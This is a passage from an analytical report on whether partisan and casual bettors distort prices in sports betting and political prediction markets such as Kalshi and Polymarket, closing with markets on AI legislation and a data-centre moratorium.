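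To test this, Levitt used an online contest in which 285 people paid $250 each to pick NFL games against the spread during the 2001–02 season. Of their 19,770 picks, 60.6% were on favourites, rising to 68.2% when the favourite was the visiting team. Levitt estimated that shading raised bookmakers' gross profit by about 23%. Because one season is a small sample, he also checked nearly 5,000 games over 21 seasons and found that visiting favourites had beaten the spread only 46.7% of the time. Someone who bet against all of them would have made a profit of just under 2%.

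Contest entrants won nothing for a single correct pick and could not stake more on the games they felt surest about, so their picks were not ordinary bets. But Paul and Weinbach, in *NFL bettor biases and price setting*, found similar imbalances in the dollars bet, and found that betting against the public's side of the spread was profitable.

A more serious limitation for studying partisan betting is that "favourite" here means the stronger team, not the team a bettor supports. Three-quarters of the contest's entrants picked favourites more often than underdogs, and they can't all have supported whichever team was stronger that week.

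Bettors also preferred favourites in Dmochowski's baseball data, where the favourites' share of the bets was 24 to 30 percentage points higher than their implied chance of winning the bet. Yet the bookmaker's average profit was 5.2% of the money staked, close to the 4.4% it would have earned from balanced bets, and Dmochowski detected no shading. This is limited evidence against Levitt because, with 1,139 games, the data are consistent with shading of up to 3.7 points, which is more than the 3.3 points by which visiting NFL favourites fell short of 50%.

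### Do supporters get worse odds?

To study loyalty itself, researchers need to measure each team's popularity. Avery and Chevalier (1999), in *Identifying Investor Sentiment from Price Paths*, assumed that some NFL bettors follow worthless expert tips, trust winning streaks too much and prefer teams that get a lot of media coverage. They found that point spreads moved predictably during the week before a game, partly in response to facts that everyone knew before betting opened. Those facts should not have moved the spread later if the opening spread had fully reflected them. People who bet on the heavily covered teams lost unusually large amounts, so the odds on those teams were too short.

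Strumpf (2003), in *Illegal Sports Bookmakers*, found a bias in the same direction in the records of illegal bookmakers in New York. The bookmakers gave worse terms on local teams, and even worse terms to customers who regularly backed those teams.

Bettors got better odds on Spanish clubs with larger followings. Forrest and Simmons (2008), in *Sentiment in the betting market on Spanish football*, examined 1,510 top-division matches from 2001 to 2005. They measured each club's following by its average home attendance in the previous season, then tested whether the gap in attendance between the two clubs helped to predict results after allowing for the odds and home advantage. If the odds had been accurate, the gap would not have helped. But for each 10,000 spectators by which a club's attendance exceeded its opponent's, a bet on that club was about 2 percentage points more likely to win.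 In 907 Scottish matches, the same gap raised the chance by about 5 points.

The advantage reduced losses the following season but did not produce a profit. A bettor who backed every Spanish team with an attendance lead of more than 20,000 would have lost 2.3% over 70 bets. Forrest and Simmons put the loss from random betting at about 16%, although the average bookmaker's margin they report implies about 12%. Supporters of big clubs did not get the full benefit, because big clubs are usually the favourites and the same bookmaker gave poor value on short odds.

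A bookmaker may offer supporters better odds on their own team to avoid losing their bets. Forrest and Simmons argue, in reply to Levitt, that a supporter who dislikes the odds is more likely to bet less, or find another bookmaker, than to back the opponent. Levitt's model takes the total amount bet on a game as fixed, so that bettor would switch to the other team. The experiments on people's reluctance to bet against their own side showed that some supporters won't back the opponent even when the bet is free.

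Suppose a popular team has a 50% chance of winning, and a bookmaker sells bets that pay £1 if it does. At 54p each, the bookmaker sells 1,000 bets and expects to earn £40. At 52p, it attracts supporters from other bookmakers, sells 3,000 bets and expects to earn £60. A bookmaker gains more from offering a lower price when supporters compare prices more closely.

The economists Egon Franck, Erwin Verbeek and Stephan Nüesch found in 2011 that bookmakers also offered better odds on popular English clubs, especially at weekends, when more casual bettors take part. These bettors therefore seem to have made the odds less accurate as forecasts, but the odds understated the popular team's chances, which is the opposite of the error that critics of political markets expect.

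One-sided money doesn't always distort the odds. *Does Bettor Sentiment Affect Bookmaker Pricing?* (Flepp, Nüesch and Franck, 2016) studied bets on whether a football match would have more than 2.5 goals. People enjoy cheering for goals, and in an average match they put more than 80% of the money on a high score. Neither side gave systematically better returns, which the researchers attribute to how easily customers can compare prices.

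| Research | Popular bet | Odds on the popular bet | Could customers easily find better odds elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avery and Chevalier | Glamorous NFL teams | Worse | No, nearly all Las Vegas bookmakers used one odds-setting agency |
| Strumpf | New York teams | Worse | No, customers relied on a bookmaker they trusted |
| Forrest and Simmons | Big Spanish and Scottish clubs | Better | Yes, on comparison websites |
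| Flepp and colleagues | More than 2.5 goals | About fair | Yes |

Competition between bookmakers could plausibly explain the difference between the American and European results. But the markets also differed in sport, type of bet and period, so four studies aren't enough to show that competition was the cause.

Bets on national teams resemble political bets more closely, because nearly all of a country's bettors may want the same result. Sebastian Braun and Michael Kvasnicka compared the odds that online bookmakers in 12 European countries offered on qualifying matches for the 2008 European Championship. In their model, supporters who overrate their national team get worse odds, while supporters who bet out of loyalty may get better or worse ones. They found that the odds on bookmakers' own national teams were biased, in a direction that varied between countries. British bookmakers have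 regularly reported large gains or losses depending on how England played, according to Forrest and Simmons. These bookmakers evidently did not worsen England's odds enough to discourage patriotic bets.

### When bettors set the odds

A bookmaker's odds reflect its commercial strategy as well as its forecast, so these biases don't show how loyal bettors would affect prices on an exchange. Comparisons between bookmakers and other kinds of market are more informative.

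Crowds do fairly badly when nobody can profit by correcting them. *Forecasting Football Match Results* found that bookmakers' odds on Spanish matches were more accurate than the predictions of people who played the football pools. On Betfair, a betting exchange, experts can bet against the crowd for as much as others will accept. Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch reported in 2010 that Betfair's prices were more accurate than bookmakers' odds across 5,478 matches in five European leagues. An exchange full of football supporters can therefore forecast football well, at least on ordinary matches where professionals bet plenty of money.

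Exchange prices were less reliable late in a game. The economist Karl Whelan found that people who bet on long shots in the later stages of matches on Betfair lost heavily, even if they had posted the offers themselves. Moshrefi found that Kalshi hockey contracts priced between 10 and 40 cents in the last ten minutes almost never paid out. Supporters who kept betting on a losing team would produce this pattern, but so would neutral traders who like long shots. Moshrefi suggests a third explanation, that traders who are losing late in a game overpay for the other side to limit their losses. None of these records show which team each trader supported.

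### Are prices worse for finals?

There is no good test of championship games for either bookmakers or the new exchanges. Moshrefi's Kalshi data cover only regular-season games. Le compares sport with other subjects but does not separate finals from other games.

There have been too few Super Bowls to detect a small market bias from their results. The NFL played the sixtieth in 2026, as Quartz notes. With 60 games, as with the 60 presidential elections, researchers could detect only a bias of about 13 percentage points or more. They would need about 880 Super Bowls to detect one as small as the 3.3-point bias against visiting favourites.

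A World Cup has more matches, but still far too few to test whether prices are accurate. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) recorded Polymarket's prices on who would win each of the 12 groups and 32 knockout matches at the 2026 tournament. The favourites won 35 of these 44 events, or 80%. If their prices had averaged 70 cents, they would look seriously underpriced, but luck alone can move the success rate in such a small sample by 12 points in either direction.

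Nationally televised games are a more useful test. Weinbach and Paul (2009), in *National television coverage and the behavioural bias of bettors*, studied bets on the total points scored in American college football games. Bookmakers set a number, and bettors choose whether the total will be over or under it. The number was too high by a statistically significant amount only in games that major networks showed nationally, probably because people like to bet on high scores in games they can watch.

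The bias in televised games is some of the best evidence that attention makes prices worse. However, finding a statistically significant bias in televised games and an insignificant one in other games does not prove that the two biases differ. The bias also reflects a taste for high scores rather than loyalty to a team, so it does not show what happens when the public supports one side.

In 1999, Roger Vergin and John Sosik examined a group of NFL games that included Monday night broadcasts and playoffs, and found that always betting on the home team was profitable. But the home team is not necessarily the more popular one, and the finding doesn't directly apply to the Super Bowl, which normally takes place at a neutral stadium.

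*The late-season bias* (2011) found that errors in NFL spreads grew during the last few weeks of each season, and that limits to arbitrage had allowed this to continue for decades. Levitt's data from 21 seasons are weak evidence of the opposite. Favourites beat the spread 47.7% of the time in the first half of the season and 48.5% in the second, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two findings could both be true, since an increase in the last few weeks might not show up in a half-season average. Late games also differ from earlier ones in more than the attention they get, since some decide who reaches the playoffs and others involve teams with nothing left to play for.

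Bets placed just before kick-off give clearer evidence about casual bettors. Paul and Weinbach, in *An Analysis of the Last Hour of Betting in the NFL*, found that offshore bookmakers took nearly a quarter of their bets on NFL games in the final hour. When the favourite's share of bets rose during that hour, backing the underdog at that point made a statistically significant profit. Late bettors were apparently not well informed, and the odds did not fully correct for their mistakes.

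Public betting can also improve a price without removing all of its errors. Alpha Architect's *An intra-week efficiency analysis of bookie-quoted NFL betting lines in NYC* (2013) summarises research that compared a private early spread from the 1972 season with the first public spread and the final one. The spreads became more informative as more people bet, but errors due to sentiment remained.

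Researchers could test finals better than they have so far. The championship series in American basketball, baseball and ice hockey add up to about 18 games a year, and 40 years of them would be enough to detect a bias of about 3.7 percentage points. Researchers could also study price movements instead of results, as Avery and Chevalier did. The final margin in an NFL game typically differs from the spread by about 13 points, but the spread moves by no more than a point between Tuesday and kick-off in 90% of games. Researchers would therefore need fewer finals to learn whether spreads regularly move toward the more popular team. They would still have to separate the effect of popularity from the effect of news, such as a report that a star player has recovered from an injury.

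### How far this carries over to politics

Wrong prices are easier to correct in sport than in elections. Bettors and bookmakers see hundreds of similar games a season, so they can discover a bias and spread their risk while exploiting it. Levitt calculates that a bookmaker with 63% of the money on favourites that win 48% of the time would lose money in fewer than one NFL season in a hundred. A bookmaker with the same imbalance on a single presidential election would have a 48% chance of losing money.

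Sports bets also settle within hours, so professionals can use the same money again the next day. A large illegal bookmaker in Strumpf's records kept a reserve of about $750,000 and expected to earn about $1 million a year. Traders could earn only a tiny fraction of that from the price gap between Intrade and Betfair in 2012.

Sports forecasters can also agree on most of the relevant facts, because teams play often and everyone can see the scores. Forrest and Simmons cite evidence that football bookmakers forecast at least as well as the best statistical model of the time. Political traders, by contrast, have to judge whether the polls share an error, and they may not find out until the votes are counted.

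The better odds that Spanish supporters received probably don't carry over to political exchanges. A bookmaker can lower the price of a bet on a popular team to attract its supporters, but nobody on Kalshi or Polymarket sets prices for that purpose, so a candidate's supporters push the price up when they buy.

Trading costs let small biases persist in sports betting, as they do on political exchanges. An NFL bettor who must win 52.4% of bets to break even has no reason to correct an error of 2 percentage points. Small biases lasted for decades in American football betting, so they could also last in political markets, where traders have far fewer results to learn from.

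## Are widely watched political questions priced worse than obscure ones?

By one measure, prices on political contracts have been much less accurate than prices on sports. Le studied 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that Kalshi's political prices differed from how often the contracts paid out by an average of 11.7 percentage points. The average gap was 2.2 points or less in sports, cryptocurrency, finance, weather and entertainment. Partisan betting could explain the larger gap in politics, but if it does, the gap should be largest for the most widely watched contests.

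### How to correct a compressed price

Le grouped trades by subject, size and time left until the contract closed, leaving out prices below 5 cents or above 95. For each group, Le estimated a and b in the equation

logit(q) = a + b × logit(p)

Here p is the price in dollars, q is the chance that the contract pays out, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If prices are accurate, a is 0 and b is 1. If a differs from 0, prices are biased toward Yes or No. Prices are too close to 50 cents when b is above 1 and too far from it when b is below 1.

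Anyone with estimates of a and b can turn a price into a corrected probability:

p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−a − b × logit(p)))

If a is 0, this means raising the odds to the power b. For political contracts on Kalshi about a week before closing, b was 1.83. A 70-cent price implies odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1. Raising 2.33 to the power 1.83 gives 4.7 to 1, a chance of about 83%. The same price on a sports contract, where b was 1.04, corresponds to about 71%. A 50-cent contract stays at 50% whatever the value of b, so compression distorts only the prices of favourites and underdogs.

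The table shows Le's estimates of b.

| Subject and exchange | 3–6 hours before closing | 12–24 hours | 2–7 days | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, Kalshi | 1.32 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Politics, Polymarket | 1.51 | 1.39 | 2.08 | 1.67 | 1.08 |
| Sports, Kalshi | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Sports, Polymarket | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.34 |
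| Weather, Kalshi | 0.73 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

Le also found the pattern when estimating payout rates without the equation. Kalshi contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time in politics, 78% in sports and 69% in weather.

Political contracts nevertheless had the best Brier score of the six subjects, 0.119, followed by finance at 0.156. The score is a penalty for miscalibration plus the basic uncertainty of the outcomes, minus a credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones. For politics, this is 0.024 + 0.242 − 0.147, so perfect calibration would have improved the score to 0.095. Political prices were therefore informative, although they were too close to 50%.

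### How much comes from the 2024 election?

A few very large contests may account for much of the compression, because Le weighted each trade by the number of contracts in it. Suppose a fifth of all political contracts traded had been bets on Donald Trump to win in 2024, bought at about 60 cents. He won, so each contract paid $1. Those trades could have added 8 points to the average gap (0.2 × 40) even if 60 cents had been a fair price.

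Le's figures may show something like this. In the worst of ten price bands, political prices differed from the payout frequency by 31.5 points, compared with 2.5 in the worst band for sports. If an error that large had recurred in every election, traders could have made enormous profits from it. The error more likely reflects a few heavily traded contracts that happened to settle the same way.

Bürgi and colleagues got a very different result when they counted each contract's daily price once, however heavily people traded it. They studied Kalshi prices from the last ten days of each contract's life, up to April 2025, and fitted a straight line relating the buyer's profit to the price. For politics the line was

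profit in cents = −1.9 + 0.022 × price in cents

At 70 cents, the fitted line predicts a loss of 0.4 cents, so the contract would pay out almost exactly as often as its price implied. The slope was smaller than in the full sample (0.034) or in cryptocurrency (0.058), and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the prices were near 0 or 100 cents, which makes the line less reliable in the middle of the range, but it is still hard to reconcile with a true chance of 83%.

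Much of the disagreement probably comes from how trades are weighted. When Le counted every trade equally, the political slope fell by an average of 0.33, from about 1.5 to about 1.2. At a slope of 1.2, a 70-cent price means a chance of about 73%. The price in a typical political trade was therefore only slightly too close to 50 cents, and most of the severe compression was in the largest trades. Either attention makes prices worse, or the largest trades were concentrated in a few elections whose favourites won.

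Le offers two reasons to think the pattern goes beyond one election. Political prices remained more compressed than average in a statistical model that allowed for related contracts settling together, though the estimated excess in b shrank from 0.156 to 0.107. Compression also appeared in most types of political contract, including state contests in the presidential election (b between 1.5 and 2.9, depending on the time left), races for governor (1.2 to 4.0) and the New York mayoral race (1.1 to 3.2). Governors' races attract less national attention than presidential ones, so if fame caused the compression, their prices should have been less compressed. Contracts about the Trump administration were less compressed than any of these (0.5 to 1.6), even though Trump is famous and divisive.

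Polymarket's similar result is weaker confirmation than it seems, because traders on the two exchanges were pricing many of the same elections.

### Why large trades looked worse

On Kalshi, b was 1.19 for political trades of a single contract and 1.74 for those of more than 100 contracts. A 70-cent price would correspond to a 73% chance in the single-contract trades and an 81% chance in the larger ones. Le found no such difference in sports.

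The worry about partisan betting centres on casual bettors, so it does not obviously predict Le's result for large trades. But the trades Le counts as "large" are not necessarily big bets. Buying 101 contracts at 40 cents costs about $40, and large trades made up 94% of Kalshi's political volume. Le is therefore comparing almost the whole market with a small remainder.

Large and small trades in the same contract at the same moment also have nearly the same price, so the difference must come mostly from which contracts people traded in large amounts, and when. Le compared trades with similar times left to run, but did not compare large and small trades within the same contract. If large trades were concentrated in the 2024 presidential contests, Trump's victories would make the prices of large trades look more compressed.

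The difference was smaller on Polymarket, at 0.28. After allowing for trades in the same market settling together, Le estimated it at 0.21, with an uncertainty range from −0.31 to 1.12, so Polymarket may show no effect. Bürgi and colleagues found weak support for the Kalshi result. They sorted closing prices across all subjects into five groups by average transaction size, and the group with the largest transactions had the steepest slope, at 0.043, compared with 0.033 to 0.038 in the others.

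### Compression is different from a partisan tilt

One-sided partisan money should not produce compression on average. Suppose a Democrat has an 80% chance of winning one race and a Republican has an 80% chance of winning another. If Republican supporters raise their party's price by 5 cents in both races, the Democratic favourite will cost 75 cents and the Republican favourite 85. The favourites still cost 80 cents on average and win 80% of the time, so the errors cancel in a calibration test that ignores party.

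Le's estimate of *a* would not reveal the tilt either, because *a* measures whether prices lean toward Yes, and a Yes contract may pay if a Republican wins or if a Democrat wins. The average *a* in politics was close to zero, but that doesn't show whether prices favored either party.

A partisan tilt can look like compression if most of the partisan money backs the underdog. This happened after the 2020 vote, when people kept buying contracts on Trump in states he had lost. In 2024, however, traders distinguished between contracts on Trump. According to *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026), Polymarket's price for Trump a week before the election was 67 cents to win the presidency but only 28 cents to win the popular vote, and he went on to win both.

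Two opposed camps can compress prices even if they bring equal money. Suppose an event has an 83% chance, and neutral traders who know this have 60% of the money. The remaining 40% is split evenly between two camps, each of which gives its own side an 80% chance whatever the evidence. If the price is the money-weighted average belief, it will be

0.6 × 83 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 70 cents

This matches Le's example. In an even race, the same traders would produce a correct price of 50 cents, so the camps' errors cancel only when the race is close. In lopsided races, these errors pull the price toward the middle. Le suggests an explanation of this kind, but the example requires 40% of the money to come from people who ignore evidence.

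Other explanations involve no partisanship:

- **Waiting for the payout.** Money tied up in contracts can compress prices a year before an election, but a week is too short. Someone who buys an 83% chance for 70 cents expects a return of almost 19% in seven days. This explanation also predicts more compression further from the result, yet Polymarket's political prices were close to accurate more than a month ahead.
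- **Overrating unlikely events.** Bürgi and colleagues could reproduce Kalshi's favourite–longshot bias in all subjects by assuming that people's average belief lies about 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%. That would turn 83% into 80%, which accounts for only 3 of the 13 points.
- **Underreaction to news.** In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, traders with very different starting opinions can leave a price 12 points too low after strong news. Political traders may disagree more than sports traders do, which would explain why politics looks worse.

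Signs of compression appeared before Le's study. *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2021) compared a statistical model's state forecasts for one election with those of a prediction market. The model gave the wrong candidate a high probability in some states, while the market's prices were too close to 50% in others. A simple average of the two was more accurate overall than either one.

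The opposed-camps and underreaction explanations fit the political pattern best, but neither shows that partisan money tilts prices toward one party. Prices could be much too close to 50% without favouring either party, and a market that is well calibrated on average could still favour the same party in every race.

### Famous and obscure races in 2024

A comparison within politics is closer to what the argument about partisan betting requires. The difficulty is that some races are harder to call than others. Comparing a market with a statistical model on the same race removes this problem. If the true chance is q, the market's price is p and the model's forecast is m, the expected difference between their Brier scores is

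(p − q)² − (m − q)²

The unavoidable uncertainty, q(1 − q), appears in both scores and cancels in the difference between them. A negative difference means the market was more accurate than the model.

Crane and Strumpf scored Kalshi and FiveThirtyEight on contests that attracted very different amounts of money. The amounts in the table are the total spent on Kalshi contracts in the month before the vote.

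| Contest | Money on Kalshi | Kalshi's score | FiveThirtyEight's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President, national | $168m | 0.185 | 0.252 | −0.067 |
| President, 56 states and districts | $47.5m | 0.041 | 0.053 | −0.012 |
| 19 Senate races | $10.1m | 0.090 | 0.094 | −0.004 |
| Control of the House | $0.42m | 0.264 | 0.233 | +0.031 |
| 24 House districts | $0.24m | 0.241 | 0.192 | +0.049 |

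Kalshi did worse relative to FiveThirtyEight's model in markets with less money, the opposite of what we would expect from Johnson's argument about national contests. In the House districts, Kalshi's Brier score was barely better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Kalshi beat FiveThirtyEight in only four of the 24 districts, and someone who used FiveThirtyEight's forecasts to bet against Kalshi's prices would have earned 58 cents per dollar before fees.

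Lack of money is a plausible cause. The districts drew less than $10,000 each on average, so a trader who knew a price was wrong could not have earned much by correcting it.

The top of the table depends on one presidential result, and the difference in the national race would have reversed if Kamala Harris had won. The comparison between the Senate and the House does not depend on her race in the same way, but it includes only 24 districts from one election. With a correlation of 0.2 between forecasting errors, those districts provide about as much information as four independent races. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of thin trading from that of a bad week.

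Another problem is that the markets differed in age. Kalshi had listed the presidential contract since early October but opened its district contracts on 31 October, six days before the election. New contracts may need time to attract informed traders, even when the race is famous.

A prominent question can attract little trading. Control of the House was one of the most important partisan questions of the election, but it drew only $424,000 on Kalshi. Republicans kept their majority, and the scores imply that Kalshi gave them about a 49% chance on average, compared with about 52% from FiveThirtyEight. Polymarket's score was 0.261, almost the same as Kalshi's. If Republican supporters were inflating their party's prices in every market, the effect was not visible in this one.

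#### A longer comparison on Polymarket

Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025), in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, reached a similar conclusion with different data. They compared Polymarket with the FiveThirtyEight, Economist and Silver Bulletin models from early August to election day, covering the presidency, the popular vote, 15 competitive states, 11 Senate races and 13 House races. Markets that had been open for only six days could not explain their result.

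They used a profitability test like Crane and Strumpf's, in which an imaginary trader bets on Polymarket according to a model's forecasts. They preferred this to the average daily Brier score because that score can reward a flaw. A model gets a better score if it drifts toward the eventual winner for no good reason and then predictably drifts back. The trader's profits depend on how much risk she will accept, but the models ranked the same across a wide range of assumptions.

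No model beat Polymarket on the presidential race, but some beat it convincingly in less visible races. Barnard College's *Professor Rajiv Sethi Publishes New Research Political Prediction and Collective Intelligence* (2025) describes these races as having fewer participants.

The result could reflect differences in the models more than differences in the prices. Gelman, who helped build The Economist's model, argues in a blog post on *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* that markets should do better with one-off information, while models should do better with regular numerical data. The 2024 presidential race had many one-off events, including Joe Biden's withdrawal and the shooting of Trump, whereas a typical House race has few. The models may have lost to the market on the presidency because they could not handle such events, and a good model might have beaten Polymarket in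 both kinds of race. Gelman also notes that a different choice in building The Economist's model would probably have improved its result, and that all these contests belong to a single national election.

Both comparisons are therefore evidence that obscure races can be priced worse than famous ones when both are judged against the same models. They do not show that partisan betting was harmless in the famous races, because more profit-seeking money there may have offset its effect.

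### Does accuracy rise with volume?

Across all subjects on Kalshi, busy markets were only slightly better calibrated than quiet ones. Bürgi and colleagues sorted closing prices into five groups by trading volume, which averaged about $1,500 per contract in the quietest group and about $280,000 in the busiest. The slope relating profit to price was 0.045 in the quietest group and 0.032 in the busiest. Based on the fitted lines, a 5-cent contract was overpriced by 2.2 cents in the quietest group and 1.5 cents in the busiest. The middle three groups had slopes of 0.039, 0.032 and 0.036, so extra volume made little difference beyond the quietest markets.

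Large markets may keep this bias because correcting it is risky and earns little. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, but the standard deviation of their returns was 33%. Bürgi and colleagues add that traders may not have known about the bias until someone documented it.

*Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (Tetlock, 2008) found that liquidity (how easily people can trade without moving the price) did not reduce pricing errors in sports and financial contracts on the exchange TradeSports, and sometimes increased them. Tetlock suggests that people who post standing offers underestimate what other traders know. Many such offers can slow the price's response to news, because informed traders have to buy all of them before the price moves.

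#### Attention on Polymarket

Mancino and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of attention itself. They took Polymarket's 1,000 largest markets from January 2024 to March 2026 and kept the 679 that had a clear Yes or No result and a usable price seven days before it. They scored each market's attention by its volume, number of transactions and number of traders, and called the top quarter "high attention". They then counted the markets whose price a week before the result was more than 25 cents from the final payout.

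| | High attention | Lower attention |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | 171 | 508 |
| Price more than 25 cents off | 19 (11%) | 145 (29%) |
| Average error | 8 cents | 18 cents |
| Share of money in markets more than 25 cents off | 35% | 27% |
| The same share without four 2024 election contracts | 10% | 27% |

Popular markets were much more accurate than obscure ones when every market was weighted equally. They were less accurate when markets were weighted by dollars, but only because of four contracts on Trump and Harris winning the presidency or the popular vote.

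The test measures how far a contract's price was from its payout, which is not calibration, though Mancino and colleagues describe accurate markets as "well-calibrated". A contract priced at 50 cents always ends up 50 cents from its payout, even if the price is fair. Polymarket's Trump contract counts as a failure because it cost 67 cents and paid $1, even though the market favoured the winner. The quieter markets may have had larger errors only because more of them were close contests.

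The quieter markets were also far from obscure. They had drawn nearly $6 million each on average, because the sample began with the 1,000 largest of more than 600,000 markets. The sample mixes elections with football finals, interest rates and military strikes, so it provides little evidence about partisan questions in particular.

Comparing whole exchanges is no better. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) points out that exchanges with more volume were less accurate in Clinton and Huang's 2024 comparison, but those exchanges also differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that volume made them less accurate.

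#### Who loses, and who moves the price

Casual bettors lose more in some subjects than in others. Jonathan Becker (2026), summarising *The Microstructure of Wealth Transfer in Prediction Markets*, reports that Kalshi's takers lost an average of 1.12% over 72.1 million trades, and makers gained the same percentage. The gap between makers' and takers' returns was 0.17 percentage points in finance but more than 7 in media and world events, which Becker calls high-engagement categories. Becker attributes the losses largely to a preference for betting Yes. People who bought Yes at 1 cent could expect to lose 41% of their money, while those who bought No at 1 cent could expect to gain 23%.

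Wide spreads can cause large losses for takers even when prices are accurate, so these losses do not show that prices in popular subjects are less accurate. Suppose an event has a 50% chance and a market's best offers are 54 cents for Yes and 54 cents for No. Takers lose an average of 4 cents on either side, but the midpoint between bid and ask is 50 cents, which matches the event's true probability. Le also used data that Becker had collected, so the two studies are not independent evidence about Kalshi.

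One-sided trading is a better indicator of partisan betting than volume is. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), which covers 1.2 billion trades, reports higher Brier scores (less accurate forecasts) in markets with more "toxic" order flow. It measures toxicity with VPIN, which rises when buying and selling are out of balance. Partisans rushing to one side would raise VPIN, but so would insiders who know the answer.

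Bartlett's evidence from Kalshi suggests that insiders were behind one-sided trading in at least some markets. Such trading predicted losses for makers in what Bartlett calls single-name markets, but not in broad-based ones. If the crowd had been buying overpriced contracts out of loyalty, the makers selling to it should have profited.

Most of the volume may have little effect on accuracy in either direction. City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* draws on a study of 1.7 million accounts with $13.7 billion in trading. About 3% of the accounts made persistent profits, and their trades predicted later prices and final results. The majority supplied most of the volume without improving accuracy, and lost money to the informed minority. On this account, a rush of casual money does no lasting damage if it attracts enough informed traders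 to profit from it, but a famous contest with many casual bettors and few informed traders would still be priced poorly.

### A comparison that would isolate attention

None of these studies compares famous and obscure political contests that are otherwise alike. Closeness is the hardest difference to control for, because close races attract attention and are also difficult to forecast. Bell's *Live analysis of prediction market accuracy*, which tracks election markets on Polymarket and Kalshi, reports an overall Brier score of 0.08 one day before the vote, but worse scores for races decided by less than 5 points. Matching races by forecasts published before the vote would be better than matching them by final margin, which nobody knew when trading.

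A fair test would pair contests on the same exchange in the same election, with similar forecasts, similar opening dates and the same number of days left. One contest in each pair would have much more news coverage or many more new traders. Trading volume alone is a poor measure of attention because most of the volume can come from one rich trader or a market maker.

The analyst would also need to estimate, before the result, which candidate had more partisan money. Trading records linked to party registration or donations could provide this. She could then estimate

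y − p = c + βL + γ(L × S)

where y is the payout, p is the price, S measures attention, and L runs from −1 to 1 according to how far partisan money favours the contract's candidate. If partisan money inflates prices, contracts with a high L will pay out less than they cost, so β will be negative. If attention makes this worse, γ will be negative too. Compression should not produce either result by itself, provided that the partisan money does not regularly favour underdogs.

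Pairing each famous race with an obscure one would remove much of the error that all races in an election share. In 2022, market prices implied Republican gains that did not happen. *How good are election prediction markets?* (2022) attributes this error to the conventional wisdom about midterms. If such an error affects both races in a pair equally, it cancels out when they are compared.

Even so, the test would need about 190 independent pairs of toss-up races to detect a ten-point difference between famous and obscure ones, and about 2,100 pairs to detect a three-point difference. A single congressional election has far fewer close races than that, so researchers would have to combine many elections, and the exchanges and their customers would change over that time.

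An exchange could learn part of the answer much faster by featuring 100 randomly chosen, little-watched races on its home page and comparing them with 100 similar races it didn't feature. If prices in such races typically move by about 5 cents in a week, this experiment could detect an average effect of about 1.4 cents. The exchange could check whether prices in the featured races moved toward the side with more partisan money, and whether they moved back when the promotion ended. A move that reversed without any news would suggest that the new bettors had distorted the price. A lasting move would be harder to interpret, because the promotion may also have attracted bettors who knew more about the race.

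## Using markets to forecast contested AI developments and AI regulation

AI is a well-known and divisive subject, but few people have bet on what lawmakers will do about it. Contracts on AI laws therefore trade more like those on an obscure congressional race than those on a presidential election, and too little trading is a bigger threat to their accuracy than heavy partisan betting.

### Bets on federal AI laws

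In May 2024, Kalshi first listed a contract on whether AI regulation would become federal law, and it has since listed a new version with a later deadline. According to Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION*, the contract pays if a bill becomes law that forbids products using large language models (the technology behind chatbots), limits how companies train them, prevents certain uses of them, or specifically restricts foreign trade in them. Quiver Quantitative recorded the 2025 version at 6 cents and called it one of the hottest markets on Kalshi, though its volume that day was only 9,330. By December 2025 it cost 1 cent, according to Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*.

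The 2026 version cost 32 cents in mid-March, according to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, and 17 cents in early June, according to ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*. The price should have fallen somewhat even if Congress was just as interested in regulation, because fewer days remained to pass a law. If a law was equally likely to pass on any day, a 32% chance in mid-March would become a 24% chance in early June. That accounts for about half the fall, or less if Congress was likely to leave major bills until December.

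Too few of these contracts have settled to show whether their prices are accurate. If every contract on an AI law cost 6 cents and settled No, it would take 49 independent contracts to reject 6% as the true chance with 95% confidence.

People have also bet on federal pre-emption, which would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. In 2025 a House committee put a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation into a budget bill. Traders bet about 120,000 units of play money on the Manifold market *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?*, which settled No.

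### The data-centre contract that reached 93 cents

In December 2025 Polymarket opened a contract on whether a moratorium on AI data centres would become law before 2027. The tracking site PolyPulse listed the contract's price as 25.5 cents in mid-March. Another tracker, Orrery, listed it as 81 cents on 24 April, up 33 points from a week earlier. By mid-May the price was 93 cents, according to Polymarket's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?*.

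Maine's legislature had passed a statewide moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Three weeks later the price was higher than before the veto, although it should have collapsed if traders had mainly been betting on Maine.

The contract's wording is a more likely explanation. It covers a bill that halts data-centre construction "anywhere in the United States". WTOP's *Nation’s first state moratorium on data centers vetoed by Maine’s governor* (2026) reported that some counties and municipalities already had moratoriums, and Polymarket's page gave a count of 54 local bans across 20 states. If a town's ordinance counted as a bill passed into law, Yes had arguably already won. Traders who were nearly sure of this could still have paid less than a dollar because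 they had to wait for the payout. At a required return of 10% a year, a 99% chance of payment in December was worth about 93 cents in mid-May.

Polymarket's page nevertheless attributed the price to a federal bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced in March. S&P Global (2026) said the bill's sweeping scope and vague plan suggested "theatrics". Someone who read only the price and Polymarket's explanation could have concluded that a national halt was almost certain.

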